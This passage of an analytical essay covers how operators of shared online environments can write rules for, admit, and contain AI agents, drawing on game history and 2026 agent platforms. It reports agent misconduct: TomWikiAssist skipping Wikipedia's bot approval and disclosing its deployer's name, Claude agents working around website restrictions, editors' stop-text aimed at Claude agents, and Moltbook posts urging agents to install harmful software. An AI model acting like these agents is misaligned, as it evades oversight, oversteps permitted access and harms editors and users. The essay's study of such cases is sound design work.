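Even a good list can miss agents that only watch. In *AFK Intel Tools Are Becoming a Problem*, a player complained about a tool that reports targets in real time while nobody is at the keyboard. The tool never interacts directly with the game's software, but the player thought it had the same effect as banned automation, and CCP's support staff could not say whether it was allowed. An operator's rules should state whether agents may watch and record other participants.

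### One vague rule in three drafts

Suppose the operator of a building world starts with the rule "do not disrupt others". One problem is that staff could use it against someone because of what other people might do. Blizzard's staff made this kind of judgment in World of Warcraft in 2006, when they warned a player, Sara Andrews, for advertising a guild friendly to gay and transgender players. The harassment policy banned insulting references to sexual orientation, and Andrews had not insulted anyone. But as Humphreys and de Zwart recount, the staff argued that such a guild would invite harassment of its members. Blizzard later backed down.

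The drafts are:

1. Do not disrupt others.
2. Do not destroy what other participants have built, or slow the server down for them.
3. Do not remove or change anything on a plot unless its owner has given you permission. Anyone may clear public roads. All agents of one deployer together may send at most ten requests a second.

| Case | Should the rule forbid it? | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
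| An agent told to gather stone takes apart somebody's half-built tower | Yes | Unclear, as it was only gathering stone | Forbids it, if the agent realises that somebody built the tower | Forbids it |
| A player advertises a club, and others reply with abuse | No | May forbid it, as Blizzard's staff did | Allows it | Allows it |
| Thirty agents of one deployer each request the map once a second, and the server slows down | Yes | Unclear, as no single agent disrupted anyone | Unclear for the same reason | Forbids it |
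| An agent clears a wall that a griefer has built across a public road | No | Unclear, as the griefer can complain of disruption too | Forbids it, because the griefer built the wall | Allows it |

The second draft, which depends on effects, is better than the first but protects the griefer's wall. The third gets all four cases right, and an agent can check everything in it before acting: who owns the plot, whether the owner has given permission, and how many requests the deployer's agents have sent.

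A griefer could still wall in somebody's plot from the outside without touching it. The operator can handle that with a warning and add a rule if it keeps happening, which is better than trying to list every possible nuisance at the start. The limit on requests works only if the operator knows which agents belong to which deployer.

### Publishing the rules

Game companies' licence agreements are a bad model for rules governing agents. Humphreys and de Zwart point out that lawyers write them to protect the company, few players read them, and companies enforce them unevenly. CCP Games, for example, forbids account sharing but admits that it does not actively pursue people who do it. Players learn from each other which rules matter, but an agent may obey a rule that everybody else ignores or treat an important one as optional. The published rules should therefore match what the operator enforces.

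Agents can read ordinary prose, but a fixed format makes it easier for a deployer's software to notice a change and block a forbidden action before the agent attempts it. Part of the third draft might look like this:

```
rule: build-1
version: 7
applies_to: people and agents
forbidden: remove or change anything on a plot
unless: the plot's owner has given permission
always_allowed: clear public roads
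if_unsure: leave it alone and ask a moderator
```

Websites have long published a similar file, robots.txt, which lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. It works only when the visitor's owner chooses to respect it. The operator of a shared environment can also block forbidden actions, because agents there usually can't act unless the server processes their requests.

A separate status page should give the current version number, any temporary restrictions, and a way for deployers to look up restrictions on their own agents. An agent that keeps no memory between sessions has to read the page at the start of each one. The server could enforce this by refusing any action from an agent that has not fetched the current version, much as the checkout block in *Worse Together* made agents read their messages before ordering. Fetching it shows that the agent has received the rules, but the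 agent may still break them, as agents did in Emergence World despite explicit bans.

The deployer should also have a duty to check the page, say once a day and before restarting an agent, and to stop any agent that can't follow a new rule. Deployers then couldn't excuse a violation by saying that their agent didn't know the rule. In return, the operator should give notice of changes except in emergencies, and keep old versions so that both sides can see which rule applied at the time. Only the operator should be able to edit the page, because otherwise a griefer could post a false rule and agents would follow it.

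### Whether displaying rules changes conduct

The best evidence comes from studies of people. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) reports a 29-day randomised trial on Reddit's science forum, which had 13.5 million subscribers. Software pinned a notice to the top of some discussions but not others. The notice listed what moderators would remove, such as jokes and medical advice, and mentioned that the forum had 1,200 moderators. The moderators judged comments without knowing which discussions had the notice.

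Across 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers, the notice made a newcomer's comment about 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules. Without the notice, the chance was 52.5%, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. Newcomers also posted 70% more comments, which should reassure operators who fear that rules scare people away.

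However, the notice may have given moderators more work. Without it, they would remove about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments. With it, those 100 comments would become 170, and moderators would remove roughly 66. Matias also could not tell whether the notice changed how people behaved or attracted better-behaved people. An operator would welcome either almost equally, but only the first would suggest that displaying rules improves the behavior of an agent that would have come anyway.

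The wording or length of a notice may matter a lot. In an earlier analysis of the trial, Matias (2016) looked separately at 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where the forum used a longer notice with many other instructions. Newcomers' comments fell by about 65% in those sessions. Because there were so few sessions, and the discussions were of a different kind, we can't tell whether the longer notice caused the drop.

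General appeals to behave well seem weaker. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, showed 4,081 participants in an imitation social media feed one of seven kinds of message, such as a reminder of social norms or an appeal to empathy. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Unlike these messages, the science forum's notice named specific things that moderators would remove. That may be why it worked, though the two experiments also measured different behaviour.

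An operator could repeat Matias's trial with agents by showing a notice to a random half of them and counting violations. Assigning the notice by deployer would be best, because agents that share instructions are likely to react to it in the same way.

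## Admitting agents and tying each to a responsible person

A deployer who opens thirty accounts under different names gets thirty times any limit meant for one deployer, and one who loses an account can open another. Before admitting agents, the operator has to decide how difficult or expensive it should be to open an account and who is responsible for what agents do through it.

### Why penalties fail when identities are free

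In the 1990s, a woman won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with a false story about her illness and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which banished her too. She then joined another group and claimed to be dying of AIDS. Friedman and Resnick (2001) retell her story in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* as an example of an identity reset. Virtual worlds had the same problem. Mr. Bungle, the most notorious offender in LambdaMOO, came back under a new name after losing his account.

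Friedman and Resnick modeled how much cooperation can survive when players can change their names for free. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both defect, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can see the full record behind a name, but a player can take a new name at no charge.

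If names were permanent, players could keep each other honest by defecting against anyone who had cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. If the others welcome newcomers, players gain by cheating every time, so the others have to treat newcomers badly enough that players prefer to keep a name with a good record. In Friedman and Resnick's model, veterans often defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway, which they call "paying your dues". Honest newcomers are treated this way too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

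Players could avoid imposing dues on newcomers by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating after any violation. That would deter selfish players, but one mistake or one griefer would end cooperation for everyone. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement does much better than dues. By their formula, dues take away about 5% of the value of full cooperation if a tenth of the players leave each round, and about 14% if a quarter leave.

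The players in this model have nobody in charge. An operator has more options, such as taking a deposit or checking who somebody is.

### How much a new identity has to cost

Suppose that a violation is worth *g* to a deployer, and that the operator detects it with probability *p* and closes the account. To return, the deployer has to pay an entry cost *c* and sit through *n* periods of probation, each costing *v* in things that the new account can't yet do. The violation doesn't pay if

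*p*(*c* + *nv*) ≥ *g*

Take a violation worth 10, a detection probability of 0.5, an entry cost of 1 and a cost of 2 for each period on probation. With nine periods, the deployer expects to lose 0.5 × 19 = 9.5, which is slightly less than the gain. With ten, the expected loss is 10.5, so ten periods are needed. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Situation | Probation periods needed |
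|---|---|
| The example above | 10 |
| The operator detects 90% of violations | 6 |
| The operator detects 10% of violations | 50 |
| Each period on probation costs the deployer only 0.1 | 190 |
| Entry costs 20 | 0 |
| A ban also closes nine other accounts of the same deployer | 1 |

The original example is hard on honest newcomers, each of whom bears a cost of 21 so that nobody can gain 10 by cheating.

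Probation also looks much weaker against agents than against players. Players find it tedious, but a deployer can leave an agent running unattended, so each period may take very little effort. The deployer can also put spare accounts through probation in advance and switch to one on the day of a ban. No operator could reasonably impose 190 periods. Charging money for entry works better, because the deployer has to pay again for every spare account.

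The last row shows the benefit of knowing who is behind each account. If the deployer stands to lose ten accounts instead of one, a single probation period is enough.

The formula applies only if deployers weigh costs and gains roughly as it describes. Measures based on it won't stop a griefer who would pay almost anything to cause distress, or a deployer who doesn't know what the agent is doing. An operator can also only guess what a violation is worth, so the formula is better for comparing measures than for setting an exact fee.

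### Multi-accounting in Screeps

Screeps is an online game in which players write programs that play for them, even while they are away. *Important Community Update Regarding Recent Events* describes how the game's developers noticed one server slowing down, traced the problem to an exploit that gave some players extra computing power to the detriment of others, and banned the players who had used it.

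Those players complained and pointed to other people's violations. The developers investigated and found that some players were running 10 to 15 accounts each. A person would struggle to play 15 accounts at once by hand, but someone who has written a program can run it on 15 accounts with little extra effort, and AI agents are just as easy to copy.

The developers admitted that they had missed the violations for too long, partly because few players had reported any. They learned of the violations from people angry about their own bans. The chance of detection was therefore probably low for most of that time, and the formula above suggests that even a high entry cost would not have been enough to deter violators.

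Enforcing the rule late also caused problems. Banned players posted hostile reviews, broke into other players' accounts, flooded the servers with traffic and leaked stolen game code. One player noticed that the number of active players had fallen in nearly every part of the game's world within ten days. Some of those lost players had presumably been duplicate accounts, so the operator had been overestimating how many people played.

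### Moltbook's registration

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, linked agents to people. The security company Wiz examined the forum's database at the end of January 2026 and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that each agent's record contained a token that a human could use to claim ownership of the agent, and that the owners' records contained their email addresses and X account names.

Moltbook did not limit how many agents one person could claim. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and anyone could have registered millions more with a short program. Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI model or a person with a script. When 10a Labs (2026) studied the forum in February for *When Agents Talk*, agents had to solve a puzzle before posting. Both a language model and a person working by hand could solve it, so passing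 did not show which one was posting.

Anyone who found a key in the website's public code could open the database, and Wiz found it in a few minutes. The database held every agent's secret key, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. Wiz's researcher also changed a live post to show that outsiders could edit the forum's posts. He contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last hole a little over three hours later. An owner could plausibly say that somebody else had written anything posted under their agent's name before then. An operator therefore has to keep agents' keys safe before it can hold their deployers responsible.

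### Who was posting on Moltbook

In Moltbook's first days, agents on the forum made news around the world by claiming to be conscious, founding a crustacean religion and declaring humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out whether the agents had come up with this themselves. Moltbook agents typically ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, usually four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the timing of its posts less regular.

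Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with values below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with values above 1.0 as influenced by a human.

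Li then looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous. The claims of consciousness, the religion and the cryptocurrency promotion all started with irregular accounts. The anti-human manifestos started with an account in the middle range. They became about seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand, so Li attributes them to humans as well. A fifth theme, agents writing about "my human", echoed the site's instructions. The origin of the sixth, secret languages, remains unclear.

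This is decent evidence that people drove much of what made the news, but the method is less reliable than its precise figures make it look. Neither the content of the posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing results, so Li relies on the shutdown to confirm them. But Li writes in one place that irregular accounts came back first, and in another that regular ones did. The manifestos may also have declined just because a fad ended, since "my human" posts became about four times rarer too. An operator couldn't use the method to screen newcomers anyway, because a person can beat it with a timer.

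Li also found what looks like large-scale multi-accounting. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in the early data, almost all of them on 5 February. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. One person probably ran all four, although the comments were more varied than a single simple script would produce.

Two studies estimated how much of the forum was harmful, and both used a language model to sort the posts. 10a Labs counted 18.28% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans welcome to observe*, sorted 44,376 earlier posts, and their figures for the same three categories add up to 18.6%. The match is less impressive than it looks:

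| Share of posts | 10a Labs | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Manipulative | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Malicious | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The studies disagree about which kind of harm was most common, and 10a Labs warns that its manipulative category may include innocent posts. They agree much more closely about malicious posts, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords, which came to about 200 a day in the 10a Labs data. A few accounts can also publish a large number of posts. Jiang and colleagues found that one agent made 4,535 nearly identical posts, less than ten seconds apart.

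10a Labs points out that a post telling agents to install harmful software is dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote it. An operator therefore gains more from knowing who is responsible for an account than from proving that the account belongs to a real AI agent.

### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has had bots since 2002, and its volunteers must approve each one before it starts work. In early March 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude began editing without approval, using an account called TomWikiAssist. According to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), the agent's deployer had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, and the agent avoided the approval process because it was slow. Gizmodo reported that the agent chose its own topics and published without human review.

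The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* gives the fullest account of what followed. One of the agent's new articles, on a betting project called Long Bets, was competent and formatted well enough to pass a casual look. But volunteer patrollers review every new article, and on 6 March they recognised the writing as AI-generated. The agent promptly admitted it was an AI agent and added a note to its user page accepting responsibility for checking its own facts. An editor blocked the account for running an unapproved bot. The agent called the block fair in its blog post *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026).

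Editors also twice posted text designed to make Claude-based agents stop, which worked the first time but not the second.

Within a week of blocking the agent, the editor asked it what its purpose was. The agent replied at length on its own discussion page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit, and gave the full name of the person it said was running it. The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name, but the agent's own post describes editors asking who was behind it. Either way, Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity. Editors could not be sure whether the name was right or, if it was, who had broken the rule.

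The agent then accused an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked others to file a formal complaint because it was blocked from filing one itself. In response, editors removed its access to the discussion page. The deployer later told Nieman Lab that he didn't see the big deal, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*.

The approval rule gave editors a clear reason to block the agent, but it could not keep the agent out, because anyone can open an ordinary account. Patrollers caught the agent because it created whole articles in a recognisable style. An agent that made small corrections to existing articles would probably have lasted longer. A second suspected agent, reported by editors on 19 March, ignored warnings and made its connection appear to come from ordinary homes.

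On 20 March, English Wikipedia adopted a policy that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite articles, with exceptions for translation and for polishing an editor's own writing, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The old guideline prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2, consistent with the discussion among "more than 40 editors" described in Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). German Wikipedia had already gone further in February, when its editors voted 208 to 108 to ban AI-generated text from discussion pages too, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

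These policies make it easier to remove what an agent writes, but they don't help editors find its deployer, the only person who can change the agent's instructions.

### Comparing the ways to admit agents

An operator can ask for several things before admitting an agent, including an agent identifier. This is a permanent credential, in practice a secret key, that the agent uses to sign its actions so that the operator can tell it from other agents.

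| Option | Cost | Privacy | How a deployer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | Staff time, and a wait for every deployer | Good, if the operator asks about the agent and not the person | Open an ordinary account, as TomWikiAssist did |
| Deposit | Money tied up, which some honest deployers can't spare | Fairly good, depending on the method of payment | Treat the deposit as the price of a violation |
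| Verified deployer | A check on each person or company | Poor, because the operator holds real names that may leak | Borrow an identity or set up another company |
| Agent identifier | Software to issue and check keys | Good, unless the key leads to a real name | Steal a key, or request a new one if they are free |
| Probation | Lost time for honest newcomers | Good | Prepare spare accounts in advance |

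Deposits are underused. Friedman and Resnick mention them only in a footnote, because someone with authority must decide when a participant forfeits the money, and people on the internet often distrust such authorities. But the operator of a shared environment already has that authority. In the example above, a deposit of 20 would replace probation. If the operator wrongly took the deposits of 2% of honest deployers, honest newcomers would lose 0.4 each on average, instead of 21.

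The main problem with deposits is that deployers differ in wealth. As Friedman and Resnick show for entry fees, a sum large enough to deter the rich will keep out many of the poor. The operator can reduce this problem by asking for a small deposit from a deployer with one slow agent and a much larger one from a deployer who wants to run a hundred fast agents. It should also give forfeited deposits to the victims or to charity, since otherwise it would profit from finding people guilty.

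Probation works better if newcomers have to do something useful. Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers with low stakes is more wasteful than requiring dues that benefit veterans. A new agent on an encyclopedia could spend its probation repairing broken links. The work would help everyone else, and the deployer would have to pay for the computing time on each spare account.

Checking deployers need not mean publishing their names, or even knowing them. Ford and Strauss argue that accountability online usually fails because identities are disposable, and not because they are anonymous. They propose gatherings at which each person who turns up receives one pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick describe a way to get a similar result by encryption, which they explain with an envelope:

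1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. An intermediary checks that she has never had a pseudonym for this environment, and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
3. She takes out the sheet and shows the operator a pseudonym that the intermediary has certified.

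The intermediary knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one, although it could guess if she used it straight away. The operator can permanently ban the pseudonym without learning her name. A deployer with many agents could hold one pseudonym and register an identifier for each agent under it, so that limits and bans apply to all of them.

This would suit a forum or a game but would be a poor choice for a market, where the operator may need to recover money from a deployer or take one to court. A market should verify deployers and take deposits. It should also store as little information about them as possible, since Moltbook's open database exposed 35,000 email addresses along with its other data.

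Wikipedia's trouble with the name suggests that any operator should get contact details privately from the deployer at registration and send a message to confirm them, instead of asking the agent later. Moltbook's claim token was a sensible way to do this, and a limit on claims per person would have made it much more useful.

In environments that also admit people, the hardest deployers to catch will be those who pass their agents off as human. The operator can discourage this by giving registered agents something ordinary accounts lack, such as a higher request limit or a direct connection to the server. Approval should also be quick, because a slow process mostly delays deployers who are willing to follow the rules.

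## Limiting harm through the design of the environment

Knowing who runs an agent mostly helps an environment's operator after something has gone wrong. Containment prevents violations by removing the ability to commit them, so it works even when an agent expects no penalty or nobody can find its deployer. An operator that can't make a harmful action impossible can often make it slow or expensive. The operator of Ultima Online adopted such measures late, after relying on players to police each other.

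### From player police to a split world

When Origin Systems opened Ultima Online in 1997, players could call guards in the towns, but anywhere else they could kill each other and take whatever the victim was carrying. Origin expected players to keep order themselves. Koster, the game's lead designer, explains in Sanderson's *Online Justice Systems* (2000) that policing the old text worlds took many skilled administrators with time to soothe hurt feelings, and that Origin did not think a large commercial game could sustain this.

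The game let players be very cruel to each other. In PC Gamer's *Pioneering MMO designer details the hard lessons learned about griefing, skinning pets*, senior producer Richard Vogel recalls a player who killed an eight-year-old girl's pet and handed her the meat. Gangs waited at busy spots and ambushed anyone travelling in a small group. Their victims ended up naked outside the banks, begging for money to buy new equipment.

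Some players formed militias, but there were too few of them and death was too mild a punishment. According to the game-design blog Zen of Design, the worst offenders were also the best fighters, and they accepted an occasional death as part of the game. Koster (1998), in *So Let's Get Practical*, added that a militia often couldn't identify the offender, and that an offender could abandon a captured character and return as a different one.

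Origin gave players more tools, including a notoriety score, bounties, and outlaw status for anyone with five reported murders in a short time. But an attack that didn't kill anyone had few consequences, and a patient killer could stay below the threshold. Strangers attacked Sanderson about once a day during the three weeks he played for his article, and killed him three times.

More than 70% of new players left within 60 days, according to Gordon Walton, a former executive producer, in MMO Fallout's *Ultima Online*. The parent company, Electronic Arts, was planning to close the game and move its players to a sequel.

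In 2000 Origin split the world into two copies. Felucca kept the old rules, while in Trammel nobody could attack a player who hadn't agreed to fight. Subscriptions roughly doubled. Altered Gamer's *History Of Multiplayer PC Games* reports a rise from 110,000 to 220,000, and a post on the game's forum, *Best Game Ever*, gives 125,000 to 245,000. It is hard to say how much of this growth the split caused, because Origin also expanded its customer service, built a tool for reporting abuse and began to remove abusive players. Zen of Design credits the change in the game's whole culture, of which the split was one part.

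The delay did lasting damage. Hundreds of thousands of people had already quit, and Walton says in Engadget's *Crowfall's Gordon Walton on how Trammel impacted classic Ultima Online* (2015) that only about 5% of former customers came back to try the safer game, and very few of those stayed. An operator that plans to open first and add protection later should assume that most of the people it loses in the meantime will not return.

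### Whether safety emptied the old world

Players who preferred Felucca complained that Trammel had drained it of people. Walton partly agrees. The killers now had only each other to hunt, which they didn't enjoy, and he thinks the game came to feel less intense and less real for everyone. In *Is the future in smaller muds?*, Koster regrets that players who founded towns in the safe world didn't have to work together to defend them, as they had before the split. These towns had "zero struggle to exist", and he considered them little more than cliques.

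Walton replies that the game kept many more newcomers than the number of killers it lost. Koster concedes that most of the early towns failed and that the later ones were a lot of fun. Felucca also remained available with its old rules, which weakens the complaint. The players who left it for Trammel had presumably never wanted to be hunted.

This seems a good enough answer for a company that needs subscribers, though it does not restore the towns Koster lost. An operator can also choose a smaller audience that wants danger, as Walton planned to do with his later game, Crowfall. The objection does not apply to a booking site or an encyclopedia, because nobody uses them for the danger.

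### What griefers do when they can't attack

Koster had warned two years before the split that griefers don't need a combat system. If they can't fight, they will use words, and if words fail, they will follow people around and get in their way.

Sanderson had the same worry about EverQuest, which was still in development and would let players opt out of fighting each other. A character whom nobody could attack would be free to block doorways, refuse to leave somebody's house, or take the monsters that others were fighting. Fansy later used monsters to harm players who could not attack him. The developers planned to give the reward for each monster to whoever had done it the most damage, so that nobody could steal it with a last-second blow. Sanderson replied that a powerful player could still do the most damage to every monster in the beginners' hunting ground.

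Changing the code still tends to work better than punishing people for exploiting it. In the text game DragonRealms, clerics could resurrect dead characters, and players expected them to first cast a spell that protected the dead character's skills. Some clerics skipped the spell to harm the person they were reviving. Staff temporarily took the spell away from several of them, which pleased the victims and made the clerics resentful. Then the developers closed the loophole, so clerics could no longer harm players this way.

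### Self-copying objects in Second Life

Residents of Second Life could write programs that ran inside the world. In October 2005 a resident released a small sphere called GriefSpawn that copied itself. The Escapist's *The Day the Grid Disappeared* reports that each copy also made copies, and the spheres spread from region to region until all of the more than 1,000 servers had gone down. No moderator can keep up with this kind of copying. If every object copies itself every ten seconds, one object becomes more than a billion in five minutes, unless the servers fail first.

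Linden Lab, the operator, responded the next day with a blunt limit that let an object pass its program to another object only on its owner's land. This would have stopped GriefSpawn, but it also broke many of the things residents made and sold. They protested, and Linden Lab soon withdrew the limit. An article in The Escapist criticized the company for getting rid of something good to stop something bad.

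Self-copying objects shut down Second Life twice in one weekend in the spring of 2006 (Terdiman, 2006). By mid-May, Linden Lab had introduced a more careful limit called the grey goo fence. According to residents in the forum discussion *Grey Goo Fence* (Chung, 2006), it allowed about 240 new objects every six seconds and counted all the descendants of one object together. A Linden Lab engineer explained in *Grey goo fence status?* (Chung, 2006) that objects that copied themselves also used up their allowance faster than others.

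A ceiling like this turns doubling into steady growth. At 40 objects a second, an attack produces 36,000 in 15 minutes, which is enough to swamp a region but not the whole world. Francis Chung, a resident whose own programs the fence had broken, understood its purpose as slowing attacks until staff could deal with them by hand.

The fence did not stop the best-known attack. In November 2006, spinning gold rings from the Sonic the Hedgehog games multiplied across Second Life. Linden Lab detected them within 15 minutes and cleared the servers, but service took about two hours to return to near normal, according to The Register's *Second life plagued by 'grey goo' attack* (2006). In TechNewsWorld's *Second Life Target of Self-Replicating Worm*, the computer scientist Stefan Savage said the author had evidently found a hole in the filters. Residents had discussed one possible hole in May, which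 was that an object could cross into the next region and reset the count to zero. It isn't clear whether the rings did this, but Linden Lab was already working by September on a way to stop self-copying objects at region borders.

The fence also restricted people who were doing nothing wrong. A resident who taught classes of fewer than ten students used an object to hand out course materials. One week in September, fewer than half of the handouts arrived. The engineer traced this to a recent change and removed it. Another resident complained that by restricting everybody, Linden Lab was spoiling people's fun on the griefers' behalf. The engineer said the lost possibilities were a shame, but told Chung and the others that only technical solutions would still work as the world grew.

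Chung sensibly suggested reducing the damage by removing the limit wherever an object's owner was present or owned the land, and making it much stricter everywhere else. Linden Lab adopted part of this at the end of May, when it exempted objects worn by residents from the limit on creating new objects. The same idea suits AI agents. A deployer's agents can have a generous limit in a space that only they use, because any mess they make there affects only the deployer.

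### SpaceMolt

SpaceMolt, the space game for AI agents, had protected areas almost from the beginning. According to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026), the developers added police to protect newcomers within three days of launching the game on 31 January 2026. The game has about 500 star systems, and each of its five empires has between five and ten heavily policed core systems. Policing thins out with distance from the core, and the space between the empires is lawless. An agent can still attack others in the core, which it couldn't do in Trammel, but police drones respond within seconds.

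In the first 18 days, 1,663 agents registered, and only one of them, called VoidBlade, destroyed other agents' ships, 12 in total. The police may have prevented some attacks, but the agents hardly fought in lawless space either. The developers think the agents were peaceful because the models behind them are inclined to please people.

The peace ended in August, when an agent called AetherWraith, which had never sent a message, wrecked the home station of a group named Ironlight Combine. The group mobilised 196.6 million credits over the next 23 hours, much of it for war, according to SpaceMolt's *AetherWraith Wrecked a Station. Then the Economy Moved* (2026).

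The software was also unsafe during the early peace. On the fourth day, the developers audited their code and fixed 28 critical flaws, including some in the login system, the rate limits and the combat rules. They compare the agents to thousands of tireless testers who find every mistake quickly. An operator should therefore audit its code before opening and expect to repeat the audit, because an agent that loses one exploit may look for another.

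SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026) describes a fleet of more than 100 accounts belonging to one player. Dozens of the fleet's ships blew themselves up in waves, and the developers worked out that the player was collecting the free equipment that came with each new ship. When they removed this reward, the fleet's ships began killing each other to earn combat experience. The developers warn that they used AI to write the post and couldn't check every detail.

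In 2000, Sanderson advised making attacks on other players much less profitable than playing the game. He was thinking of robbery, and suggested restricting what a killer could take from a corpse. For SpaceMolt's fleet, the equivalent would be to give no experience for destroying a ship run by the attacker's own deployer. A deployer that had hidden the connection between its accounts would still profit.

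### The griefing ratio

Vitalik Buterin of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports a large blockchain, borrowed the word "grief" from gamers to describe strategies that harm other participants and also cost the attacker something. Buterin (2018), in *Discouragement Attacks*, considers an attacker who gives up some income in order to reduce everybody else's, so that they leave. He measures such attacks by a griefing factor, as *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors* explains, which is the ratio of the harm done to the cost to the attacker:

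griefing ratio = victims' loss ÷ attacker's cost

*The Triangle of Harm* (Buterin, 2019) makes an upper limit on this ratio a design goal. The operator doesn't have to know why anyone would attack.

Suppose an agent sends 1,000 unwanted messages at a cost of $0.001 each. Each message wastes ten seconds of a reader's time, which at $30 an hour is worth about 8.3 cents. The sender pays $1 and the readers lose $83.33, so the ratio of the readers' loss to the sender's cost is about 83. If the operator charges the sender another cent per message, the sender pays $11 for the same damage, and the ratio falls to about 7.6.

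The operator could do other things instead:

| Measure | Sender pays | Readers lose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $83.33 | 83 |
| Fee of one cent per message | $11.00 | $83.33 | 7.6 |
| Filter that removes nine in ten before anyone reads them | $1.00 | $8.33 | 8.3 |
| Fee and filter together | $11.00 | $8.33 | 0.8 |
| Limit of 50 messages per deployer | $0.05 | $4.17 | 83 |

The filter does almost as well as the fee and doesn't charge honest senders, although it will sometimes delete a message that somebody wanted. To get the ratio down to 1 with a fee alone, the operator would have to charge about 8.2 cents per message, and many honest senders would object.

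The limit of 50 messages does not change the ratio, but it results in the smallest loss. It protects better than a fee against an attacker with plenty of money, because it reduces how much damage one deployer can do instead of making each piece of damage more expensive. It fails if the attacker can register as 20 deployers.

The ratio leaves out whatever the attacker gains, and it depends on a guess about what other people's time is worth. If one reader in a thousand falls for a scam and loses $200, the scammer will pay $11 to send the messages. An operator can still use the ratio to find the ways of causing trouble in its environment that take the least money or effort, and fix those first. GriefSpawn would have been near the top of the list, because its maker closed a world with 70,000 residents by writing one short program.

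### Tool permissions

An agent acts through the commands that its environment offers, so the simplest way to contain it is to leave out harmful commands, such as Emergence World's arson tool. In a building world, a new agent could have commands for looking around, talking, and building on its own plot. The server would block any demolition that the plot's owner hadn't permitted, so an agent couldn't break that rule.

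Deployers want this kind of control too. One SpaceMolt player lost a new cargo ship when his own agent self-destructed it. According to SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void*, he then hid the self-destruct command from his agents so completely that they couldn't find out which command they were barred from running. It would have been easier if the game let deployers switch off commands for their own agents.

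The operator's server has to enforce these permissions, because an agent may try to get around an instruction or a web page's warning. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude agents had worked around restrictions on real websites, and that in most of these cases they should have stopped.

New accounts should also have less power to do harm than old ones. In DragonRealms, players created throwaway characters to pick up weapons that dead adventurers had dropped, then passed the weapons through friends to their main characters. Sanderson's remedy was to ensure that a new character could achieve less by such tricks than an established one. An operator of agents could, for example, let a new agent receive goods at once but make it wait a week before giving any away.

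### Consent before contact

Ultima Online also let guilds agree to fight each other. If the leader of one guild declared war on another and the other leader declared war in return, their members could attack and rob each other without becoming criminals. The server recorded the agreement, so nobody had to argue about it afterwards. At Simutronics, the company behind DragonRealms, staff had to decide for themselves whether a player had consented to a fight, and they could not agree on whether insulting somebody counted as consent.

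For agents, the same arrangement could cover messages and trade offers. An agent would send a short request, and the server would block anything further until the other side accepted. The requests could themselves become a nuisance, so the operator should limit them and apply each refusal to every agent from the same deployer.

It may be unwise to let agents decide which contact requests to accept. SpaceMolt's agents tend to rescue stranded ships, so the developers made the game's computer-controlled pirates send fake distress calls under the names of real players. The calls fool the rescuers every time. An agent that helps this readily will probably accept most requests, so its deployer should be able to decide in advance who may contact it.

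### Rate limits per deployer

Many virtual worlds apply their limits to the wrong thing, such as each object rather than the resident who owns it. Second Life Wiki's *Limits* states that an object may send up to 5,000 instant messages an hour. If that were the only limit, a resident with a hundred objects could send 500,000 an hour.

The problem is worse with agents. According to *Dispatches from the Void*, one SpaceMolt player runs about 200 agents, and a single session of Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 flies 154 ships. SpaceMolt's *Month Two* (2026) reports that recorded events fell by 56% overnight when the fleet that had been blowing itself up left the game. One player had apparently generated more than half of the activity in a game with thousands of registered agents.

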